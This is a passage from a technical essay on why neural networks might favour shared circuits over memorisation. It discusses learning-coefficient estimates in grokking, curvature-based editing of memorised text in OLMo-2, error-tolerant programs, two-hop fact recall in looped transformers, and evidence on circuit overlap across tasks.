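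At larger learning rates, λ peaked at a lower value and the delay was shorter. Cullen and colleagues measured the delay as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. They offer the link to λ as an interpretation and do not derive it from the dynamics of gradient descent.

The estimate for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's step size and the strength of its pull back towards the solution. Cullen and colleagues therefore kept these settings fixed and compared only changes and trends. Even then, a fall in the estimate could partly reflect smaller weights and lower curvature, since the sampler works at a finite tolerance. The curves are good evidence that the region around the network became broader during the transition, but weaker evidence that the network's exact learning coefficient fell, and they don't show that the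 broader region caused the transition.

To test whether the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same task with p = 53 and estimated λ before and after the transition in the 168 that grokked. The relationship was consistent in direction but weak. Its direction is also hard to interpret, because Lakkapragada defines the change as the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, and then says that this difference is negative, which would mean that free energy rose.

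Another possible test is how λ grows with the size of the task. In a 2023 hackathon project, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob found that the estimated λ of generalising networks grows linearly with p, as Lakkapragada reports. Linear growth would be expected from a circuit with a fixed number of neurons, each with about 3p weights. A lookup table for a fixed share of the pairs should have to fix a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as p², because the number of pairs grows with p². But linear growth alone doesn't show that a network has learned the rule. At a fixed width, Cullen and colleagues' upper value for memorisation, ½pK, is also linear in p, because the width limits how much the network can memorise.

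In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes a contrary result from an experiment on fitting a sine-shaped function. A wide ReLU network, used as the memorising model, had a lower estimated λ than the generalising model, which was a linear model whose inputs were already sines and cosines. A linear model with independent inputs has no spare directions, so all its parameters count towards λ, while a ReLU network can have very many spare directions. The reuse argument compares two solutions within the same network, so this result isn't a direct counterexample, but it does show that a low λ can't identify a generalising solution when the architectures differ.

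### Memorisation, rules and weight size

Before these measurements, *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explained grokking in terms of weight size. In this account, a memorising circuit, which the network learns quickly, competes with a generalising circuit, which it learns slowly. To produce confident answers, the memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, while the generalising circuit does not. Above some amount of training data, weight decay therefore favours the generalising circuit. This is the same crossover as in the earlier comparison between a general circuit and n memorised examples, but measured in weight size instead of nats.

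*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for networks trained on Latin squares, which are tables with q rows and q columns in which each of q symbols appears once in every row and column. The table for addition modulo q is one example. The ReLU network has q² hidden neurons, one for each cell, so it has room to memorise every answer. It is trained on a random share of the cells. The theorem covers every network that has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give the right answer on the training cells by a fixed margin.

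For modular addition, even the worst of these networks approaches perfect accuracy on the unseen cells as q grows, whatever fixed share of the table the training data cover. The same holds for the table of any finite abelian group, where the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. The proof starts from a network that fills in the whole table correctly with weights of known size. The networks with the smallest weights can't have larger weights than this one. Networks with weights that small and many wrong answers are few enough that a random sample of cells is very likely to expose all of them.

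Small weights don't help if the table has no rule to find. Gu and colleagues also prove that no learner that sees only the training cells can reliably reach any fixed accuracy on the other cells as q grows, if the table is drawn at random from all those that satisfy the row and column condition.

In one experiment with q = 97, networks were trained on ten tables made by shuffling the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table. Shuffling keeps the shared structure but makes the table look irregular. One shuffled table has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial. All 30 runs memorised the training cells and then generalised, with a median final accuracy of 1.000 on unseen cells. On comparison tables built from random matchings, whose polynomials are just as dense, 24 runs fitted the training cells but ended with accuracy below 0.0014 on unseen cells.

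In a very wide linear network, shared and separate solutions have the same learning coefficient but differ in the size of their weights. The theorem extends this result about weight size to a nonlinear network large enough to hold the whole lookup table. It applies in the limit of large tables, and to networks that have reached the smallest possible weights. Gu and colleagues did not show that their trained networks had reached them.

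## Does heavy use make a circuit more fragile?

A shared circuit needs fewer parameters and smaller total weight than separate circuits, but an error in it harms every task that uses it. Suppose 20 equally common tasks share an adder, one of its weights has a curvature h of 1, and this weight drifts 0.1 from its solution value. The average loss rises by ½ × 0.1², or 0.005. If the weight belonged to a separate adder for one task, the loss on that task would rise by the same amount, but the average over all tasks would rise by only 0.00025.

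Heavy use therefore makes each parameter more fragile. A weight in a separate adder could move √20, or about 4.5, times as far as a shared weight for the same rise in average loss. But the separate solution has 20 times as many such weights, so which basin is broader depends on how we measure breadth. The separate solution is flatter in its steepest direction, where its curvature is h/20 instead of h. But if we add a small random error to every weight, the average loss rises equally in both solutions, because their total curvature is the same.

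The shared circuit has the larger basin volume, as in the equal-frequency calculation. At nh = 1,000, its extra steepness lowers the log volume by about 1.5 nats per parameter, while the 19 copies that sharing avoids would have lowered it by 37.

### Rare inputs put little pressure on a network to share

Real tasks are not equally common. If a share f of the inputs use a parameter, its curvature is fh and its cost is

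½ · ln(1 + fnh).

| Share of inputs that use the parameter | Cost at nh = 1,000 (nats) | Cost at nh = 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 5% | 1.97 | 5.41 |
| 1% | 1.20 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.35 | 3.45 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 2.31 |

Suppose a network already has an adder with ten parameters, and 5% of its inputs involve a new kind of quantity. At nh = 1,000, adding a second adder for these inputs lowers the log probability by 19.7 nats. Sending them through the existing adder makes it slightly steeper, which lowers the log probability by 0.3 nats. Ignoring interfaces, reuse is more than 250 million times as probable as a second adder. If the new quantity appears in only 0.01% of the inputs, the second adder lowers the log probability by 0.48 nats, and reuse is only 1.6 times as probable.

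Interface parameters for a rare task narrow the loss basin as little as the other parameters that only this task uses, so reuse is still preferred, but only very slightly. For a fixed number of tasks, sharing has the greatest advantage when all of them are equally common.

"Rare" here refers more to the number of examples than to their proportion of the data. With a thousand times as much data, the second adder for the 0.01% of inputs would carry a penalty of 23 nats, and the pressure to share would be strong again. The local learning coefficient counts a quadratic direction as ½ no matter how rarely the network uses it.

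### Sorting a language model's weights by curvature

If this is right, steep directions in a trained network should carry computations that many inputs need, and shallow ones should hold material that few inputs need. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested a similar idea on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with openly available training data. The prediction is compatible with earlier findings that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved. The sharp directions differ from one memorised example to the next, so each is shallow in an average over many examples, whereas the curvature of a mechanism that many inputs share adds up.

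The full Hessian of such a model is too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats the two factors of a weight's gradient, the incoming activation and the derivative, as independent. For each weight matrix, they collected both factors over about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found the principal directions of each. Each pairing of an activation direction with a derivative direction gives one component of the matrix, whose curvature is approximately the mean square of the activations along the first direction times the mean square of the derivatives along the second. If an activation direction carries a signal on only one token in a thousand, its mean square is a thousandth of what it would be if it carried that signal on every token, and the curvature of every component that reads from it is lower by the same factor.

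Memorised passages and ordinary text used different parts of this spectrum. At one late layer, memorised passages activated the bottom half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

The researchers then edited two weight matrices in each of three late layers. They kept the steepest components, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The share of a set of memorised web passages that the model could continue word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an extra loss of about 0.18 nats per token.

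Performance on ordinary text held up partly because of the method's design, which removes components with low average curvature. Removing these should do little harm on average, so it is more informative to look at which abilities suffered.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised web passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorised quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
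| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

In the two rows of trivia questions, the model's performance dropped much more when it had to retrieve the answer from its weights than when it could read the answer in the prompt.

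In a second experiment, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that the network could only memorise. Removing shallow components from its first and last layers reduced the share of these images that received the memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share that received the correct label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, although the network had never seen the correct labels for these images in training. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So the network already had a general mechanism for these images, but the memorised labels had overridden it. Networks trained with more weight decay typically showed a sharper division between the two parts of the spectrum.

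A simpler edit weakens the case that curvature is what matters. The researchers tried removing the smallest components of the weight matrices, without using activations or gradients. In the 7B language model this worked about as well, with 3.0% of the web passages and 17.5% of the quotations surviving and a slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the vision transformer and in a smaller language model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the simpler one. The researchers also chose which layers to edit by testing on memorised passages, and they don't claim that the edit removes memorisation completely.

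### Why did arithmetic suffer?

Editing the model harmed arithmetic more than any other ability except reciting memorised text. This is surprising if a language model has one general adder, since we might expect to find it among the steep, widely used components. In one problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a test of multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

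Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need narrowly used directions. They add that shallow directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure. Another possibility is that arithmetic looks shallow because it is rare, since K-FAC curvature depends on how much of all the text uses a component. If only one token in a thousand involves arithmetic, a single adder used for prices, dates and ages is still shallow on average, as a memorised passage is, and the edit would damage both. Measuring curvature on arithmetic problems alone would help distinguish these explanations, because a shared adder should then be steep, while individually memorised answers should stay shallow.

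Factual knowledge followed the expected pattern more closely. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by at most a few percentage points, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate because the researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data and ranked relations by a property that correlates with frequency.

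### Circuits that tolerate errors

Some computations suppress small errors in a weight before they reach the output, whereas so far we have assumed that an error reaches the output in proportion to its size. This suppression changes the exponent λ as well as the steepness.

Daniel Murfet's *Simple versus Short* (2024) makes this point with Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine by reading that machine's rules from a tape, where they are written as code. Murfet gives each symbol of the code a small probability w of being misread, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous parameter space. If a single misreading can change the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w. The excess loss is proportional to the square of that probability, so it grows as w² and λ is ½.

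Now suppose that the machine runs the program three times and takes a majority vote. Each reading has its own independent chance of error, so if one misreading spoils a run, the vote is wrong with probability

3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 3w² − 2w³.

At w = 0.01 this is about 0.0003. For small w the loss grows as w⁴, so λ is only ¼. In general, if the output error is proportional to w^m, the loss is proportional to w^(2m) and the parameter contributes 1/(2m) to λ.

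Two separate copies of a parameter can therefore have a lower λ than one shared copy. If the error in each separate copy is cubed before it reaches the output, each copy contributes 1/6 to λ, for a total of 1/3. A shared parameter whose error reaches the output unchanged contributes ½. The advantage also holds with limited data. If the loss on an input that uses a parameter is ½w⁶ for a separate copy and ½w² for the shared parameter, then with the earlier Gaussian prior and 1,000 examples, the penalty is about 2.5 nats for the two copies and 3.5 for the shared parameter.

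But a shared circuit can be error-tolerant too. If errors in the shared parameter also reach the output as cubes, it contributes only 1/6, and the shared circuit again has the broader basin. A shared circuit also needs only one copy of any extra machinery that suppresses errors, whereas each separate circuit needs its own. Separate copies need more error tolerance as the number of tasks grows. T copies contribute T/(2m) in total, so they have a broader basin than an ordinary shared parameter only if m is greater than T. With 20 tasks, errors would have to reach the output as at least the 21st power. The example shows that separate circuits can have the broader basin, but it gives no reason to expect them to be more tolerant than shared ones.

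Majority voting also works differently in a neural network. The universal Turing machine makes a new random error each time it reads a symbol, so running the same code three times helps. A wrong weight in a network is wrong by the same amount every time, so three runs of the same circuit would repeat the mistake. The network needs either copies of the circuit with different weights or a later step that removes small errors, such as a ReLU neuron that stays off unless its input exceeds some margin. In the second case, the weight can vary within that margin without affecting the output.

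When the two copies have different weights, one can act as a backup for the other. If the output is wrong only to the extent that both copies are wrong, the error is proportional to w₁w₂ and the loss to w₁²w₂². The loss is zero along two crossing axes, as before, and λ = ½. A single ordinary parameter has the same λ, so the backup adds nothing to it. Murfet mentions "backup heads", attention heads in transformers that take over when others fail, as a possible real case, but says that nobody knows whether training favours error correction.

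### An exact example and its limits

In a small program, one can count the errors that matter. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, analyse a Turing machine that accepts strings containing the letter A. They run it for two steps on six inputs (A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB) and consider 30 possible misreadings of its code.

One misreading makes the machine reject after it has found an A. It can spoil the answer on three of the six inputs, and its curvature is three times that of a misreading that can spoil the answer on only one. Heavier use raises the curvature here, but the number of affected inputs doesn't determine it alone. Another misreading, which stops the machine from moving to the next letter, also affects only one input but can do so in two ways, and its curvature is four times that of the other misreading that affects one input. If a program sends two groups of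 inputs through separate circuits, each with its own set of rules, no single error in one set affects the other group, so by the same formula every Hessian entry that links the two sets is zero.

Of the 30 misreadings, 24 never change the answer on these inputs when they occur alone. Murfet and Troiani prove that if a machine gives the right answer despite any C errors of the permitted kinds, then

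λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)),

where d is the number of permitted kinds of error. With only these 24 permitted, d is 24 and C is 1, so λ is at most 6. Without any tolerance the bound would be 12. Among the other six misreadings, some have effects that can cancel, so the Hessian for all 30 has only four curved directions.

The restriction to permitted errors matters because error correction cannot fix every error. If the machine misreads the rule for its last step, no later step can correct the mistake. Majority voting also adds rules to the code, and the machine can misread those too. A program with error correction may therefore have a higher λ than the original once every part of it can fail. Murfet and Troiani do not claim that adding error correction lowers λ over the whole parameter space.

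### Short and simple are different

A program is short if its code has few symbols, and simple in Murfet's sense if its λ is low. Unused symbols add nothing to λ and used ones add at most ½ each, so short programs tend to be simple. But two programs of the same length that give the same answers can have different λ if one tolerates errors better, and a longer program can have the lower λ. The same is true of circuits, so using fewer parameters and having a broader basin are different properties.

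The two ideas are more closely related if we count the precision each parameter needs. At a loss tolerance of one millionth, a weight with a loss of w² must be correct to within 0.001, which takes about three decimal digits. A weight with a loss of w⁶ can be wrong by 0.1, so one digit is enough. The two tolerant copies from the earlier example therefore need two digits in total, one fewer than the single ordinary weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) develops this connection for neural networks. It proves that there is a code that describes the parameters and then the data, with an excess length that depends on the local learning coefficient when data are plentiful.

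A low λ therefore means that a solution needs little precision in total. This can happen because one circuit is used for many tasks or because separate circuits are less sensitive to errors. Researchers have to look at the circuits themselves to find out which is the case.

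## Can networks reuse circuits, and do they?

The reuse argument assumes that a network's architecture allows the shared solution. If it doesn't, training can't find that solution, however broad its basin would be. What an architecture allows depends on whether the computation is needed for different inputs at one layer, at different positions in a text, or at different depths.

### Reuse at one layer and across positions

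Any network can use the same weights for different inputs at one layer, as long as the inputs arrive in a common format. For example, an adder in layer 10 might read its two numbers from particular directions in the activations of layer 9. If the network represents the numbers in both prices and dates along those directions, the adder works for both. If it represents dates along other directions, interface parameters in earlier layers have to convert them. The adder can't use a date that reaches the right format only in layer 12.

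Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, and each layer applies the same weights at every position. A circuit in layer 10 that adds numbers can therefore add two numbers at the start of a document and two more at the end without a second copy. The architecture forces this kind of reuse, so it isn't evidence that training tends to find broad basins.

Reuse at different depths is harder. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when it also moves between positions. If a computation needs the result of another computation of the same kind, it has to happen in a later layer, where the first circuit's weights aren't available. The network then needs either a second copy of the circuit or tied weights, where the architecture forces several layers to use the same weights.

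### Storing a fact twice

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to look up who performed the song (John Lennon) and then who his wife was (Yoko Ono). Lennon is the bridge entity that connects the two facts. The second lookup can't start until the first has finished, so it happens in later layers. If only the early layers store the fact about Lennon's wife, the later layers can't retrieve it.

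Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this problem by training an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The facts linked 2,000 entities by 200 kinds of relation, with 20 facts about each entity, or 40,000 in total. The training data contained every fact on its own and 273,600 two-step questions built from 95% of the facts. The remaining 2,000 facts never appeared in a two-step training question.

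The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the other 38,000 facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Its accuracy on two-step questions about isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues located each lookup by replacing individual internal activations with those from a slightly different question and recording how often the answer changed. The first lookup was complete by layer 5, and the second happened in the layers above it. For questions about isolated facts, layer 5 still represented the correct bridge entity and the second relation, but the upper layers didn't produce the answer. The researchers inferred that the upper layers held a second copy of only those facts that training questions had used in the second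 step.

Results from a second task support this explanation. The network had to compare two entities, for example by age, which also takes two lookups. But neither lookup depends on the other, so the same lower layers can do both at once, at different positions in the text. One copy of each fact is enough, and on this task the network did answer questions about isolated facts correctly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same design but varied which of the two facts was isolated. Accuracy improved late in training when only the first fact was isolated, but stayed near chance when the second was. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplied as internal activations instead of text, without any two-step questions. This substantially raised accuracy on the questions the model had failed. The result is good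 evidence that the upper layers had lacked the facts, but still indirect evidence of double storage, because neither experiment identified the same fact in two sets of weights.

Wang and colleagues measure a circuit's complexity roughly by the number of facts it stores. In their main experiment, memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, or 313,600 items. The circuit with two lookups needs at most 78,000, and a circuit that could use one copy of the facts for both lookups would need 40,000. The two-lookup circuit already reuses its second copy, since each fact in it serves about seven training questions on average. As this count would suggest, generalisation came sooner when there were more questions per fact, and enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio made no difference. Generalisation also came sooner with stronger weight decay, so the cause may be the size of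 the weights rather than the breadth of the basin.

In an ordinary transformer, a preference for broad basins disfavors a second copy of the isolated facts. No training question uses that copy, so the weights that could hold it are free to vary. Each of the 2,000 isolated facts has one of 2,000 entities as its answer, so specifying all the answers takes about 15,200 nats. A solution that stored them twice would therefore fill a far smaller part of parameter space than one that didn't, without lowering the training loss.

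### Looped models

A looped transformer runs the same stack of layers several times, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. The second pass can then look up facts in the same weights as the first. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version in which the last four layers shared the weights of the first four. The network began to answer questions about isolated facts, but it learned these much more slowly than questions about the other facts.

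Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared one, two, four and eight passes through a four-layer stack, again with 40,000 facts. With one pass, the network failed completely to combine isolated facts. With two, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 epochs (rounds through the training data), and with four, after about 2,000. An eight-layer transformer without loops does as much computation as two passes but never combined any of them correctly, so the weight sharing mattered, not just the depth.

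They also trained looped models on longer chains of facts, adding one fact each time the model mastered the current length. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but very few more to reach 19. We would expect this if the difficult part is building one lookup circuit that the network can then apply repeatedly. Another model, trained with eight passes on chains of up to 16 facts, could follow chains of 24 when it was allowed more passes. But too many passes lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, which limited how long a chain it could follow.

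The looped version that Zhang and colleagues trained had the following accuracy on invented facts and on facts from Wikidata, a public database.

| First fact | Second fact | Invented facts | Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training questions | Used in training questions | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Used in training questions | 97% | 98% |
| Used in training questions | Isolated | 97% | 79% |
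| Isolated | Isolated | 84% | 66% |

Tied weights make the stored facts available to both lookups, but the result of the first lookup must also be in a format the second can use. In an ordinary transformer, the activations for a bridge entity at layer 5 did not resemble those for the same entity at layer 1, with a cosine similarity of about zero. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, show how much this interface can matter. They trained a looped transformer on two sets of 5,000 facts with no entities in common, and used only the first set in two-step training questions. The model recalled every fact in one pass. After that pass, it identified the correct bridge entity with a probability of essentially 1. Yet it correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions about the first set and 8.3% about the second. Fu and colleagues note that their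 test is harder than the one by Kohli and colleagues, who isolated only 5% of the facts in a single connected set.

The activations that represented the bridge entity were only loosely aligned with the entity's embedding, the vector that represents it when it appears as an ordinary input. Without retraining the model, the researchers took the embedding of the entity the model had identified and mixed it into those activations between the two passes. When the embedding made up a tenth of the mixture, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. When it made up about half, accuracy on both sets approached 100%.

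The shared lookup therefore already existed, and most of the failures came from its interface. The repair used the model's existing embeddings and added only one adjustable number, the mixing proportion. Reuse at two depths can therefore need very few interface parameters, far fewer than would cancel the reduction from sharing a circuit. The DiscoLoop architecture has a similar conversion built in and reached nearly perfect accuracy in fewer training steps.

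These results don't show that training favours reuse, because tying layers together changes the parameter space and removes many of the solutions with separate copies. A looped network can still memorise, as the one Kohli and colleagues analysed did before it generalised. Its memorising and generalising solutions lie in the same parameter space, so this transition is closer to the comparison needed for the argument, but the accuracy curves don't show which solution has the broader basin.

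An ordinary transformer can also avoid the depth limit by writing out its intermediate steps (chain of thought). Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name returns as ordinary input to the first layer, so the same lookup circuit can use it. This solves both the storage problem and the format problem.

But double storage doesn't explain every two-step failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests 8-billion-parameter models on questions with all the facts in the prompt.

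Each question gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and asks for a birth year. Even after training on a trillion tokens, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The models didn't have to recall any facts from their weights, so they must have failed at linking the two steps.

### Short programs and broad basins

Depth also matters for a more general claim, that solutions with short descriptions have broad basins. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs. In the program version, a learner starts with a uniform prior over all T-bit strings, each treated as a program. If a function needs only C bits, the other T − C are free, so roughly a fraction 2^(−C) of all strings compute it. Short programs therefore have exponentially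 more prior probability, much as solutions with many free weights fill more of parameter space.

For a neural network, Bushnaq starts with a uniform prior over a box in parameter space and chooses any setting w* in the box. Let C(w*, ε) be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the box in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε of those at w* on every possible input. He proves that a Bayesian learner's total expected error over N predictions, in bits, is at most

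C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total error of w*.

A setting that predicts well and has a large volume around it therefore guarantees good predictions. The bound holds even when new inputs come from a different source than the earlier ones, but it requires a stricter definition of breadth. A weight that affects the output only on inputs outside the training data is free under the local learning coefficient but may not be free under this definition.

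This bound doesn't imply that short programs have large volumes. That would also require Bushnaq's conjecture that a network's error exceeds that of any program by at most the sum of the program's length, a fixed number of bits for simulating the machine that runs the program, and the Nε term. He thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. For example, a family of polynomials would count as a network under his definition, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves like one over programs.

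Ordinary transformers have a similar limitation because their depth is fixed. A program can store a 1,000-bit subroutine once and call it ten times in a row, each time on the previous result. A transformer without loops would need copies of the subroutine at ten depths, taking about 10,000 bits, and with too few layers it couldn't run the program at all. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, and transformers that use chain of thought are more promising candidates. Both can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory.

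Bushnaq originally thought this ability would be enough, but he couldn't complete the proof. He needed to stop unused parameters from interfering with the computation, whatever their values, and his attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. If the factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program would carry a penalty of 2,000 bits. Spare units in linear networks cause the same kind of problem.

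### Do trained networks share circuits between tasks?

Early evidence was mixed. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues froze trained networks and learned masks that showed which weights each function needed. They found that common networks often learned the same function again in different weights instead of reusing it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found more sharing in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They compared the circuits that the language model GPT2-Medium uses to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something and to name the colour of an object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, and interventions on the heads indicated that both circuits followed largely the same process.

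High overlap between circuits can be less informative than it looks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. They first treated each attention head and each MLP block (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers) as a single component. With their main method, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index (the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two circuits) of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of each circuit's components were shared, even though the tasks included addition, logic and school science questions. Removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as removing its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

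Results differed for individual neurons, where only closely related tasks had overlapping circuits and removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for whole components. The method also matters, because the circuits that two methods found for the same task were less similar than the circuits that one method found for different tasks.

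Two tasks can use the same attention head or MLP block without using the same weights in it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that, on average, 73% of the heads that represented a task were the same for two styles of prompt, and that these heads produced the same outputs in both. When different tasks used the same head, however, it often produced different outputs for each. The overlap between prompt styles fits a shared circuit with an interface for each style, but the overlap between tasks may only mean that several circuits occupy the same component.

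Tasks can also share only the interface. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both require a yes or no answer, and notes that the overlap could come from how the model processes answers rather than how it combines evidence. The paper also describes a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, who changed the wording of the task about people and found the same circuit with extra connections on its input side. Those connections look like interface parameters for the new wording.

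A stronger test is to connect learned functions in a new way and see whether they still work. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports such a test on a network that had learned addition, multiplication and squaring on binary sequences. The researchers isolated the weights for each operation and combined the operations to compute a(a + b), without any further training. One route added a and b and multiplied the result by a. The other squared a, multiplied a by b and added the two products. Both reconstructed the function, so the output of one operation could serve as the input of another. But the researchers chose the connections, and the experiment doesn't show that the network would have learned them on its own.

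### When a language model does not use its own adder

Arithmetic allows a closer look at reuse because the same sum can appear in many forms. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. One feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The feature is active for the written sum 36 + 59, and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet value. The model is reusing something closer to one entry in an addition table than to a complete adder. Each entry is small, so reuse saves parameters only if the interface that extracts the two final digits is also small, or if many entries share it.

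*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter most for arithmetic written as symbols, computer code and word problems. As the researchers included more neurons from each format's ranking, the overlap between the three groups rose and then fell for all four basic operations. The most important neurons therefore formed a small common core, while lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. A shared circuit with a separate interface for each format would produce this pattern, although a low-ranked neuron could also belong to a separate circuit for its format.

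A model that has a good adder may not use it. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons with the most influence on the answer. The last column of the table shows the approximate share of these neurons that also belonged to the circuit for digits, converted from the paper's Jaccard index. The share expected by chance is about 1%.

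| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard index with the circuit for digits | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation in Italian was 0.47 and not statistically significant. Similarly, on individual problems written in words, a model was almost always wrong when it hardly used its circuit for digits, and more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, though it still often failed. Replacing activations in the circuit confirmed that its causal role helped to predict which problems the model solved.

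One of the 13 models was Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same addition mechanism for months and plain sums, so reuse in one pair of formats doesn't guarantee it in another. A plausible explanation is that the model has an adder but doesn't reliably convert number words into its inputs, especially in Italian. Arithmetic problems written in number words are probably rare in the training data, so fixing this conversion would reduce the training loss very little. When a model does use the circuit and still fails, the error could come from converting the result back into an answer, but de Varda and colleagues didn't identify the algorithm that the neurons carry out.

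They also have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy or when it should stop doing so. Overlap scores can change for reasons unrelated to reuse. In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee revisited Anthropic's comparison of the same text in different languages and found that the measured overlap in active features rose with the length of the text. They suggest that weak, spurious activations or features unrelated to the meaning might dominate the score.

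Even clear evidence that a network shares a circuit doesn't show that training reached that solution because its basin is broad. The network might share a circuit because it lacks room for several copies, because weight decay favours a smaller total weight, or because adapting an existing circuit takes fewer training steps than building another. Any of these could produce the same overlap. To distinguish them from the effect of basin breadth, researchers would need to compare shared and separate solutions with equal loss in the same architecture, estimating the local learning coefficient of each and recording how often training reaches it.

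## Does training find the broader solution?

A Bayesian learner favours large basins by construction. Gradient descent starts at one random point and moves downhill, so it may or may not do the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, divide the question into two parts. Let A and B be two regions of parameter space with low training loss, such as the networks with one shared adder and those with a separate adder for each task. Then

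log(P(A)/P(B)) = log(V(A)/V(B)) + log(D(A)/D(B)).

P(A) is the probability that training ends in A, and V(A) is the probability that a random initialisation lies in A. D(A) is P(A) divided by V(A), the factor by which training has raised or lowered that probability, so the equation holds for any training method. Breadth predicts the outcome only if the volume term outweighs the density term. This requires the measure of volume to match the distribution used to initialise the network. The two regions also need the same training loss, because training moves probability towards lower loss. Finally, training has to treat regions of equal loss roughly alike.

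Training does not find the broader solution inside a single basin. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with small steps shrinks the initial spread of a parameter by a factor of e^(−ht) after time t. If two directions start with the same spread and have curvatures of 10 and 1, the spread after one unit of time is about 8,100 times as large in the shallower direction. In a Bayesian posterior with plenty of data, the ratio would be only √10, or about 3.2. Scherlis and Belrose therefore doubt that training samples from the posterior. They find it more plausible that the total probability of ending in each basin follows the basin's volume, regardless of how training spreads that probability inside the basin.

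### Which volume should count?

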